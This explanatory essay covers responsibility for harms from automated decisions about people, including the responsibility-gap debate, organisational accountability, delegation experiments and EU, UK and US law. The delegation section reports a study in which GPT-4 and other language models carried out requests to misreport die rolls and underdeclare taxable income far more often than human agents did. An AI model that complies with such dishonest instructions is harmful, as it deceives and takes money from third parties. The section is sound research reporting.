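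The warnings came from people with relevant knowledge, including Whiteford and the Dutch tax authority's own lawyer. Acting on the warnings would have been expensive. Robodebt was a budget measure, so admitting the fault meant giving up expected savings as well as refunding debts, and every new debt notice added to the cost. Stopping cost Amsterdam much less, which probably made the right decision easier. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Australia's benefits agency consult advocacy groups when designing such programmes, while changing course is still cheap.

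Compensation came years after the harm. Michigan settled seven years after it stopped automatic fraud findings, and Australia was still agreeing to new payments a decade after Robodebt began. Elderly patients can die before they are compensated. When the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let the nH Predict case continue, three of the nine named plaintiffs were the estates of people who had died.

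## Who is responsible when an AI system's decision harms someone?

The organisation that chose to use the system is usually responsible, and some of its managers and the developer may be too. An employer or agency normally decides whether a machine's output takes effect, so decisions about people rarely fit the argument some philosophers make, that nobody deserves blame for a learning system's harmful mistake because nobody could control or foresee it. People more often escape blame because many of them had a part in the decision. Sometimes a junior employee takes the blame for a system she had little power over.

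### The responsibility-gap argument

The argument dates from 2004, when Matthias claimed in *The responsibility gap* that the makers and users of learning machines increasingly lack the control they would need to be fairly held responsible. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A learning machine doesn't fit this division because its behaviour depends partly on what it learns after leaving the factory. In one of his examples, an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the meeting she misses costs her company a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, and the building's owner did nothing wrong.

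The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined a weapon that kills soldiers who are trying to surrender, and concluded that neither the programmers, nor the commander, nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for the deaths. He thought using such weapons would therefore be wrong. Matthias thought that society couldn't do without learning machines and would have to change its morals and laws instead.

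Both arguments have roughly this form:

1. Someone deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The developer, deployer and reviewer of a learning system can't control or foresee its particular outputs.
3. The system itself can't deserve blame.
4. So when one of its outputs harms somebody, nobody deserves the blame.

The job applicant who got a rejection email minutes after finishing a personality assessment is a test case. Suppose her low score was a mistake and she would have been good at the job.

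Most people accept the first premise, but it excuses less than it seems to. A manager who never asked whether anyone had checked the assessment can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know it was unreliable, because he should have asked. A person's control can also come before the harm. A drunk driver may have little control over his car when he hits someone, but he controlled whether to drive.

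The second premise is the weakest, because the employer could have looked at the applicant's score before the rejection email went out. Unlike an elevator, which has to act at once, a hiring system can wait for that check. A language model's verdict is harder to predict than a score, but the employer can hold it back just as easily.

#### Knowing the error rate but not the victim

The employer couldn't see that the score was wrong about this applicant, but it could have known roughly how many applicants the score would be wrong about. Suppose a trial had shown that 5% of the tool's rejections are people the employer would have wanted to interview, and the tool will reject 8,000 applicants. Before switching the tool on, the employer should expect about 400 mistaken rejections, even though it can't tell which applicants they will be. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the number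 will almost certainly fall between 340 and 460.

Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. He writes that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular one won't fail, so it doesn't establish who is responsible when it does. But people don't normally excuse a foreseeable harm because no one knew who the victim would be. If a factory owner releases a chemical that he knows will poison about one villager in a thousand, not knowing which villager doesn't excuse him.

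Philosophers have made the same reply about weapons, arguing that a commander who could have kept an autonomous weapon in storage controls whether it harms anyone. Sparrow partly agrees. He wrote that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot remains responsible. He sees a responsibility gap only when a machine acts for reasons of its own. The system that scored the applicant's personality doesn't do that, so even Sparrow wouldn't see a gap in the applicant's case.

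A defender of the idea of a responsibility gap could answer that the employer is responsible for deploying the tool but not for rejecting the applicant. This distinction seems thin, since we blame a drunk driver for the injury as well as for driving drunk. Still, it is hard to say how much blame is fair. A manager who skipped a two-day check may have caused 400 wrongful rejections, or hardly any if the tool happened to be good. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such luck should affect how much blame someone deserves.

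The conclusion can still be true in some cases. Suppose the employer tested the tool carefully, found that it made fewer mistakes than its recruiters, and gave every applicant a chance to appeal. Deploying it was then reasonable, and it may be nobody's fault that the applicant lost a job. The same thing happens when a fair-minded recruiter reads an application properly and misjudges it. Matthias himself gives an example that involves no learning. A technician steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. The philosopher Peter Königs has argued that responsibility gaps needn't worry us much when they occur.

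The third premise is hard to dispute for the tools now in use. Employers can protect later applicants by switching off a scoring tool, but the tool doesn't feel guilt or suffer from a penalty.

Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes his conclusion look broader than it is. An applicant could be owed compensation even when nobody deserves blame.

Part of the dispute is about what responsibility is. *Responsibility gaps and technology*, a paper on the history of the debate, traces the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology. On one view, resentment towards a person is appropriate because she is responsible. On another, our practices of resenting, forgiving and demanding apologies are more basic, and a responsible person is someone to whom they properly apply. The second view makes it easier to accept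 that a society might come to hold employers responsible for their software, much as parents answer for some of what their children do.

### Responsibility when no individual is at fault

An organisation can be at fault even when its members have good excuses, so excusing each individual, as in this argument, does not clear the organisation. Suppose the company's purchasing manager relied on the developer's statement that it had tested the assessment. The developer had tested it on sales staff and assumed that the employer would check it for apprentices. The recruiter noticed some odd scores, but nobody had told him where to report them. These people would have known enough to stop the tool only if they had shared what they knew.

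The philosopher Christian List argues that some organisations are agents in their own right, with procedures for weighing reasons and acting on them, and can be responsible as groups. The company in the example could have asked for a test on apprentices and made it somebody's job to collect complaints. It can also apologise, reconsider the applicant and change its process, which a remorseful recruiter can't do alone. Unlike Königs, List thinks society should accept new AI technologies only if it can fill any responsibility gaps they create.

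The usual objection to holding an organisation responsible is that it can't suffer, so the penalty falls on people who did nothing wrong. Taxpayers, for example, bore nearly all of the cost of Robodebt. Blaming the organisation can also let its managers off. These are good reasons to look for individual fault as well, but they don't show that the organisation was blameless.

#### Taking responsibility in advance

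People can also take on responsibility. One proposal in the debate about autonomous weapons would require military commanders to accept blame in advance for whatever their weapons do. The problem is that blame depends on fault. A commander who did nothing wrong isn't guilty just because she made that promise, and one who did something wrong would deserve blame even without it.

A more modest proposal is that people can make themselves answerable for a harm, whether or not they were at fault. Being answerable means having a duty to explain what happened and respond to the person harmed. People can take on this duty before or after the harm by saying that they do, much as a patient permits an operation by consenting to it. For example, a head of recruitment could put her name on every automated rejection and promise to answer questions about it.

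This would help the applicant, who may not know whom to ask. However, the head of recruitment still couldn't explain a score that nobody understands, and the people most at fault may be the least likely to volunteer. An employer could avoid the second problem by making it part of the job to answer for these decisions.

If nobody volunteers to take responsibility, someone has to assign it. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* recommends assigning it mainly to people who had control beforehand and expected to benefit personally. In the hiring case, that would be whoever chose the tool and set its cut-off, at least if they stood to gain from the 500 hours of reading it saved. It would never be the applicant, who had no say. But this approach could miss a salaried manager who bought the tool carelessly and gained nothing from it.

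#### Different gaps, different remedies

People use "responsibility gap" for several problems. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes splitting it into two, one about knowledge and one about control. A more detailed scheme from the same debate separates four things that can be missing. The table's examples and remedies apply this scheme to decisions about people.

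| What is missing | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who deserves blame | Everyone in the hiring process took reasonable care, but the applicant still lost the job | Compensation that doesn't depend on fault |
| An explanation from one person to another | The recruiter can't tell her why she scored low | A simpler tool, or staff who understand it |
| An explanation to the public | A minister can't tell parliament how a welfare tool picks claimants to investigate | Records that outsiders can inspect |
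| A sense of duty before anything goes wrong | Nobody at the company thinks preventing wrongful rejections is their job | A named person with the time and power to do it |

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unresolved. A company that pays every wrongly rejected applicant £500 has compensated them, but its recruiters still can't explain the scores. The missing sense of duty is probably the most harmful problem because it lets the same mistake continue, as it did when the Dutch tax authority's managers failed to act on their legal adviser's warning.

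#### Could a gap be welcome?

John Danaher, a legal philosopher, argues that some responsibility gaps may be good when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients has no right answer, and she may feel guilty for the rest of her life whichever patient she chooses. If a machine chose, nobody would have to carry that guilt.

The argument is strongest when the options are equally bad and the people affected accept the procedure. But a lottery would also spare the doctor, and it is much easier to explain to a grieving family. Institutions may also be tempted to call an ordinary choice tragic. If a hospital has only one ventilator because somebody decided not to buy a second, that person should still have to answer for that decision, even if a machine chose which patient got the ventilator. Rejecting an apprentice on a bad score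 isn't tragic in Danaher's sense, because the company could have read her application.

### Many hands and the nearest human

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener takes the opposite view to the gap argument. He thinks AI creates an abundance of responsible people and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them.

In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum called much the same difficulty "the problem of many hands." Teams in several companies build a piece of software, others configure it and others use it, so when it fails there may be no single person whose action explains the harm. In the applicant's case, everyone from the developers to the recruiter can blame someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says more generally that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible for what it did.

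In a true responsibility gap, nobody involved had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame, so the gap would remain however much we found out. In a case of many hands, several people had some control and knowledge, and a record of who set the cut-off, when, and on what evidence would make it much easier to divide the responsibility. Organisations that don't keep such records can make a case of many hands look like a gap. They have some reason to, since people are less likely to press a complaint if they think nobody could have known.

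Nissenbaum also warned that people would use the computer as a scapegoat. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) describes how Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system when its fares rose sharply in 2017, after its main domestic rival went bankrupt. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms.

Blame can also fall on one person, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, a human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its owners. The Detroit officers blamed for a false facial recognition match were partly in this position, although they could have investigated better.

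In the hiring case, the recruiter is an obvious person to blame. If company policy requires him to review every rejection, managers can point to that policy when a journalist or a court asks what went wrong. One way to judge whether he deserves the blame is to ask whether a conscientious person with the same hours, information and authority would have caught the mistake. If he had one afternoon to review 8,000 rejections, such a person would have missed it too, and the fault lies with whoever designed the job. If he had time to read the applicant's file but played with his phone instead, much of the fault is his.

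### What an organisation owes before anyone is to blame

Accountability, in Mark Bovens's sense, means that an actor answers to a forum, which can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional body or the press. An actor can be held accountable in this sense before anyone has established blame.

Suppose the applicant complains to a regulator with power over the employer. The employer would have to explain what the assessment measured, who chose the cut-off and whether anyone could have changed the result before the email went out. The regulator could ask why nobody read her file, and then order the employer to reconsider her or change its process. It could do all this without first finding anyone at fault, although the answers might show that someone was.

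Bovens's approach also weakens the common excuse that a model is too complex to explain. An employer that can't say why the model gave the applicant a low score can still say why it chose to rely on a score it couldn't explain, what tests it ran and what it did about earlier complaints. People made these decisions, and answering poorly for them is itself a failing.

For cases with many hands, Bovens describes four ways to decide who must answer:

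- *Corporate:* the organisation answers as a single body.
- *Hierarchical:* the person at the top answers for everyone below.
- *Collective:* every member answers for the whole.
- *Individual:* each person answers for what she herself did.

The individual approach is the fairest but the slowest, and outsiders usually lack the information to use it. The collective approach is unfair to the employee who objected. The hierarchical approach is quick and gives leaders a reason to find out what their staff are doing, but it can end in a symbolic resignation, like that of the Dutch cabinet over the childcare benefits affair. It makes most sense for the applicant to start with the company as a whole, because she can identify it without inside knowledge and it is in the best position to work out who did what.

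All of this depends on the forum having real power. A complaints desk that can't reopen a decision, for example, doesn't hold anyone to account.

### Does delegating to a machine change the person who delegates?

If people behave worse when they act through a machine, it matters much more who is responsible for delegated decisions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this, from 13 experiments with a total of more than 8,000 participants.

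Several of the experiments used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so someone who saw a 2 and reported a 6 made an extra four cents. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them, and the researchers varied how participants instructed the machine.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
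|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to how explicit the lie has to be. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to tell the machine to report a 2 as a 6, whereas one using the dial only has to favour profit and the machine determines how to misreport the result.

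The last row probably overstates the effect, because only the setting at the accuracy end of the seven-setting dial counted as honest. A participant who chose the setting next to it counted as a partial cheat. The main results still held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that between a third and a half of participants cheated as much as possible in this version.

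A hiring manager who wanted to avoid older applicants could face a similar choice. He could write a rule that rejects everyone over 50, but that would be plainly discriminatory, and he would know he was doing it. If he instead asks a tool to find recruits who resemble the company's youngest and lowest-paid staff, he may get much the same list without setting an age limit.

#### Machines that do as they are told

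In the next experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating on the die rolls, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the machine to cheat more often than the human. In a second task, participants decided how much of their earnings to declare for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted the machine to declare 82.9% on average and the human agent 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

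The agents themselves differed much more. The table shows how often they carried out requests to cheat as much as possible.

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income | 26% | 61% |

The human agents refused even though they could earn a bonus by complying. Three other language models also mostly complied. A general reminder about fairness did little to stop the three newer models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each participant's instructions, worked best. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

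An institution that replaces staff with software may lose people who would have refused to cause harm. A caseworker told to send debt notices that she knows are false can object, leak the instruction or resign. The software that averaged people's incomes for Robodebt could do none of these things. Some staff will still comply, though, and Robodebt had many human officials.

#### Shifting the blame

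Feier and colleagues tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from blame. In 2019 they had 149 people at a German university solve logic puzzles and then choose whether to use their own answers to decide another participant's payment or delegate. Half could delegate to another person and half to an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose payment was at stake could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

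Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines more easily than to other people. In the machine group of their experiment, after a bad result, people who had delegated to the algorithm got an average reward of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for those who had relied on their own answers (p = 0.041). In the group with human agents, the corresponding rewards were €0.83 and €0.73, and the difference was not significant.

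The evidence for this is weak. A significant difference in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't show that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two kinds of delegation about one time in five. Participants also didn't seem to exploit the effect, since the shares who delegated to the algorithm (56%) and to a person (46%) didn't differ significantly.

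Other experiments have had mixed results. Feier and colleagues cite one study in which discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a person, and another in which sharing a decision with a machine didn't significantly change how responsible people felt. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous when their partner had chosen to hand a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random, so they don't seem to have punished the choice to delegate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating can make people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. So delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse, and the effect probably depends on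 the task and on how people give their instructions.

#### From the laboratory to institutions

Laboratory games leave out most features of an institution. Participants in the die-roll experiments acted alone, for a possible bonus of 60 cents, and faced no penalty for cheating, which cost only the researchers money. A hiring manager has colleagues, lawyers and a reputation to think about, and doesn't usually keep the savings. However, the die-roll task does predict some behaviour outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transport, and the savings at stake for an institution can run to millions.

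People also give vague instructions to other people. A director who tells her staff to cut the benefits bill by a tenth, and doesn't ask how, is just as removed from the result as someone who gives a vague goal to a machine. The participants who used the dial were never compared with people who gave an equally vague goal to a human agent. But in an earlier experiment that the paper on the collective risk dilemma cites, people who shared out money through human agents tended to pick the agents who gave the least away.

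We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how many employers or agencies will use software to do things they wouldn't do openly. The finding most likely to carry over to them is that people ask for worse conduct when they can set a goal and leave the method to someone or something else. Institutions set goals like this all the time, including the savings Australia's government expected from Robodebt.

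Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Unlike a manager's spoken hint, the cut-off, target or written prompt an institution gives its software can stay on file, where a regulator can read it and ask who approved it.

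## What does the law now require of automated decisions?

EU law generally forbids organisations from making consequential decisions about people by machine alone. UK law now allows most such decisions if the person affected can object and have a human review them. The United States has no general federal rule, and the newest state laws mostly require companies to tell people about the software and offer some form of review. In all three, an organisation can lawfully rely heavily on a score if a person plays a real part in the decision. Much of the detailed law doesn't apply until 2027 or later.

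Suppose a company scores its warehouse workers' productivity by counting the items each person scans. One worker's score falls because her scanner is faulty for two weeks, and the company dismisses her mainly because of that score. Her legal options depend on where she works and on what her manager did before the company sent the dismissal letter.

### Restricting decisions made by machine alone

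Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The Court of Justice of the EU treats this as a prohibition, so it protects the worker even if she never objects. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
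- EU or national law authorises it and includes safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Neither exception would help the warehouse much. It would struggle to show that it had to dismiss someone without a human decision, and regulators doubt that employees consent freely when they could lose their jobs for refusing.

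Having someone press a button isn't enough to avoid Article 22. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

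#### When the score is the decision

The organisation that calculates a score often isn't the one that acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only a general outline and cited trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision about her, but the bank didn't know how the score worked.

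In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, the agency could avoid Article 22 and the borrower would have nobody to ask for an explanation.

The ruling also mentions ending a contract, so it may help the warehouse worker if an outside firm calculates her score and her employer nearly always follows it. But the case was about predictions of whether people will repay, so applying it to productivity scores would extend the ruling. The Court also didn't specify how much an employer must rely on a score to be relying on it "strongly". If the employer runs the software itself and a manager then exercises real judgement, Article 22 probably doesn't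 apply, even if the score carries just as much weight.

#### The UK's looser rule

The UK inherited Article 22's general restriction on solely automated decisions when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows them by default. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make them on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. The restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about solely automated decisions and let them give their views, have a human intervene and contest the result.

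Under UK data protection law, the warehouse could let software dismiss the worker, as long as a person reconsidered the decision if she asked. Employment law might still make the dismissal unfair. The 2025 Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

#### California's ban on robot dismissals

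California has adopted its own narrow ban. From July 2027, the No Robo Bosses Act bars employers there from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, but it doesn't cover hiring (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called it the first law of its kind in the country (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

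### Requiring a person to review the decision

The strength of a rule against solely automated decisions depends on how it tests for human involvement. These tests have become more specific since Green's survey of oversight policies.

| Rule | What it asks of the reviewer |
|---|---|
| UK Information Commissioner, on recruitment | A real chance to influence the result before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it |
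| California's privacy regulations (January 2027) | Understanding and evaluating the output, considering other relevant information, and authority to change the decision |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (January 2027) | Authority to override, training, attention to the primary evidence, no defaulting to the output, and enough information to understand it |
| California's SB 947 (July 2027) | Corroborating the decision with the data behind the output or with other evidence |

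The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has the most demanding definition. Reviewers must know the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. They must also consider "primary evidence", which for the warehouse worker would presumably include the repair log for her scanner. This last requirement is probably the most useful part of the definition, because reviewers do best when they have information the system lacked.

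California's corroboration rule is weaker because it lets the reviewer check the score against the same data that produced it. A manager who looked up the worker's scans would see the same false low count that the software used, because both came from the faulty scanner. An earlier draft of the bill required an independent investigation, but legislators removed that requirement. The final version does forbid employers to use an output that a reviewer can't corroborate or has found to be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

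None of these American rules sets a minimum review time for each case or protects a reviewer who overrules the system more often than the employer wants. A company could therefore train its managers and give them full authority, but allow them only one afternoon to review several hundred dismissals. Colorado's attorney general could argue that such managers were defaulting to the output, but would need evidence of how they worked.

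Californian employers must corroborate a dismissal before it happens, whereas a worker in Colorado has to request a review after she has lost her job. Colorado companies have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state's rules list factors such as the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of a review and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses has to support its refusal with specific evidence. Refusing this worker would be hard to justify, because a dismissal does serious harm and a warehouse doesn't dismiss thousands of people a day. An employer rejecting 8,000 applicants could justify a refusal more easily.

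The EU goes further for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Its 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the rule into national law. California's SB 947, by contrast, covers only employees. Legislators deleted earlier wording that would have protected independent contractors and restricted the "deactivation" of their accounts.

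### Imposing duties on high-risk systems

The rules on solely automated decisions rely on people to notice problems in their own cases. The EU's AI Act instead tries to prevent harm by making the system and the organisation around it safer. It classes systems as high-risk based on their use, and its list includes recruitment, dismissal, credit scoring, public benefits, and some uses in policing and the courts.

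A system on the list can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task and doesn't materially influence the outcome. But one that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Scoring a worker's productivity from her personal data is profiling, so the warehouse's software would be covered even if managers made every final decision.

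Four articles matter most for decisions about people.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every result, although people often read it that way.

**Article 26** requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, keep logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it starts using such a system. Deployers must also tell individuals when a system on the list makes or helps make decisions about them.

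**Article 27** requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how they will use the system, who could be harmed, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. This applies to public bodies, private companies providing public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A welfare agency would therefore have to do the assessment, but a private warehouse wouldn't. Such a requirement might have made it harder for the Dutch tax authority to ignore what its all-or-nothing repayment rule did to families.

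Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output has the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so a worker would still have this right if a manager was involved.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the main duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so claimants may find it hard to use in practice before December 2027.

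#### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the nearest American equivalent. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and most deployers to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact. The state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with SB 26-189.

Some duties on developers survived. Developers must tell deployers what a tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, how it can fail and how a person should review its output. They must also announce material updates, and both developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years. These duties address part of the supply-chain problem that Sharma and Molamohammadi described, but the law doesn't require anyone to test whether the tool is accurate or fair.

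Discrimination law still gives employers a reason to test automated systems for bias. California Civil Rights Council regulations, in force since October 2025, prohibit employers from using automated systems that unlawfully discriminate. According to a comparison of state laws in the National Law Review (2026), how well and how recently an employer tested for bias, and what it did about the results, can count for or against it in a dispute.

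SB 26-189 also makes it harder for developers and deployers to shift liability for discrimination to each other. If a tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, courts must divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer in proportion to each one's fault. Contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's violations are void, with an exception for developers whose tool a deployer misused.

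### Requiring notice and correction

Colorado now relies mainly on disclosure. Before using a covered tool, a company must clearly notify people, though a prominent posting or link near the point of contact is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how the person can find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

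She can then ask to see her data and have factual errors corrected. The law doesn't require companies to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", which could be a problem for the warehouse worker. Her scan log accurately records what the scanner registered, but it is wrong about how much she did. She would have to persuade the company that this makes the data materially inaccurate. If the company replied that she was only disputing her score, she would need to ask for human review instead.

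Colorado's law has wide exemptions, so some people affected by automated decisions won't receive notice. The Colorado General Assembly listed public benefits among the covered areas, but the state's Department of Law thinks the law doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The law also excludes many fraud-prevention tools. A Colorado agency that built its own version of Michigan's MiDAS would probably be exempt for both reasons. Health insurers and hospitals covered by federal privacy rules are also largely exempt, except as employers.

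Under California's SB 947, an employer that relied primarily on an automated system to make a decision about an employee must say so in a separate written notice when it tells her about the decision. The notice must also state that a human corroborated the system's output and name a person she can contact. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data the system used about her. An earlier draft would have given workers a copy of their data from the previous 12 months.

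Delaware's new rule, which starts in January 2027, applies when a company supplies a report about someone and another organisation uses it to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The rule applies whether or not software is involved, which avoids arguments about how much the machine contributed, but it doesn't cover an employer that relies only on its own records.

### How one word changes who is protected

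These laws apply at different levels of machine involvement. Suppose the worker's manager could have behaved in any of four ways:

- **No review:** the software sends the dismissal letter.
- **A glance:** the manager sees the score and confirms the dismissal within seconds.
- **A real review:** he reads her supervisor's notes and talks to her, but the score remains his main reason.
- **A minor factor:** he has already decided that her work is poor, and the score makes him slightly more confident.

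| Law and its test | No review | A glance | A real review | A minor factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "solely" | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not | No |
| California's privacy regulations: "replace or substantially replace" | Covered | Probably covered | No | No |
| California's SB 947: "primarily" | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Covered | No |
| Connecticut's 2026 Act: "substantial factor" | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear |
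| Colorado's SB 26-189: "materially influence" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Only if it affected the outcome |

(The GDPR row assumes that the employer calculates the score itself. If an outside firm does, the SCHUFA ruling might extend Article 22 to a real review.)

Laws that cover more decisions usually impose weaker duties. The GDPR forbids most of the decisions it covers, but an employer can avoid the ban by giving a manager a genuine say in the decision. Colorado's law covers many more decisions but mainly requires the company to explain them and, where reasonable, reconsider them. Legislators may be reluctant to pass a law that is both broad and expensive to comply with.

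A narrow test such as "solely" also gives employers a reason to overstate human involvement. The parties are likely to dispute what the manager did in each case, and the employer holds nearly all of the evidence. SB 947 partly deals with this by requiring an employer that has been shown to use an automated system to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause that does this opens by referring to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently left over from an earlier draft, so an employer might argue that it doesn't cover dismissals. The Act doesn't define "primarily", so courts or the Labor Commissioner will have to.

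Colorado's test has two parts. The AI system's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A tool that only summarises a worker's file for her manager wouldn't count unless it also produced a score or recommendation. The second part is hard to apply because nobody can observe what the manager would have done without the score.

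The state's Department of Law proposed a way round this in August 2026. The draft presumed material influence whenever the decision-maker had seen a person's score and the result agreed with it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). The company could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent judgement. Such a rule would sometimes apply to a manager who barely noticed the score, but the worker would not have to prove what the manager was thinking. The department revised the draft in October, after receiving more than 60 comments, and adopted the final rules on 19 November.

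### What the dismissed worker could demand

Suppose the American rules have taken effect, and the warehouse dismissed her after a real review but still mainly because of the score.

| | GDPR | Colorado | California (SB 947) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the system's role | Guaranteed only if the decision counts as solely automated | Within 30 days | In writing, with the dismissal |
| Access to her data | A copy | Access on request | A description |
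| Correction of errors | Inaccurate personal data | Factual errors, but not scores | No right under this Act |
| A fresh human decision | If the decision counts as solely automated | Where commercially reasonable | No |
| Who can enforce it | Regulators, or the worker in court | The attorney general only | The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor |

In the EU, she loses her strongest rights if the manager really exercised judgement. She keeps the right to see and correct her data, which might be enough to reveal the faulty scanner. From December 2027 she should also be able to ask for an explanation under the AI Act. If the manager only glanced at the score, the dismissal probably breached Article 22, and the regulator could fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

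In Colorado, she would keep her rights despite the manager's involvement, because the score materially influenced the decision. She could ask for a reviewer who must consider the repair log, so she has a better chance of a second decision there than in California. But if the company ignored her, she couldn't sue under this law. The attorney general would usually have to offer the company 60 days to fix the problem before taking it to court. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

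SB 947 gives her the earliest notice. She can call the contact person and explain about the scanner, but she has no right to have anyone reconsider. The civil penalty of $500 per violation is unlikely to deter a large employer. Workers can't recover lost wages under the Act, although they may be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026).

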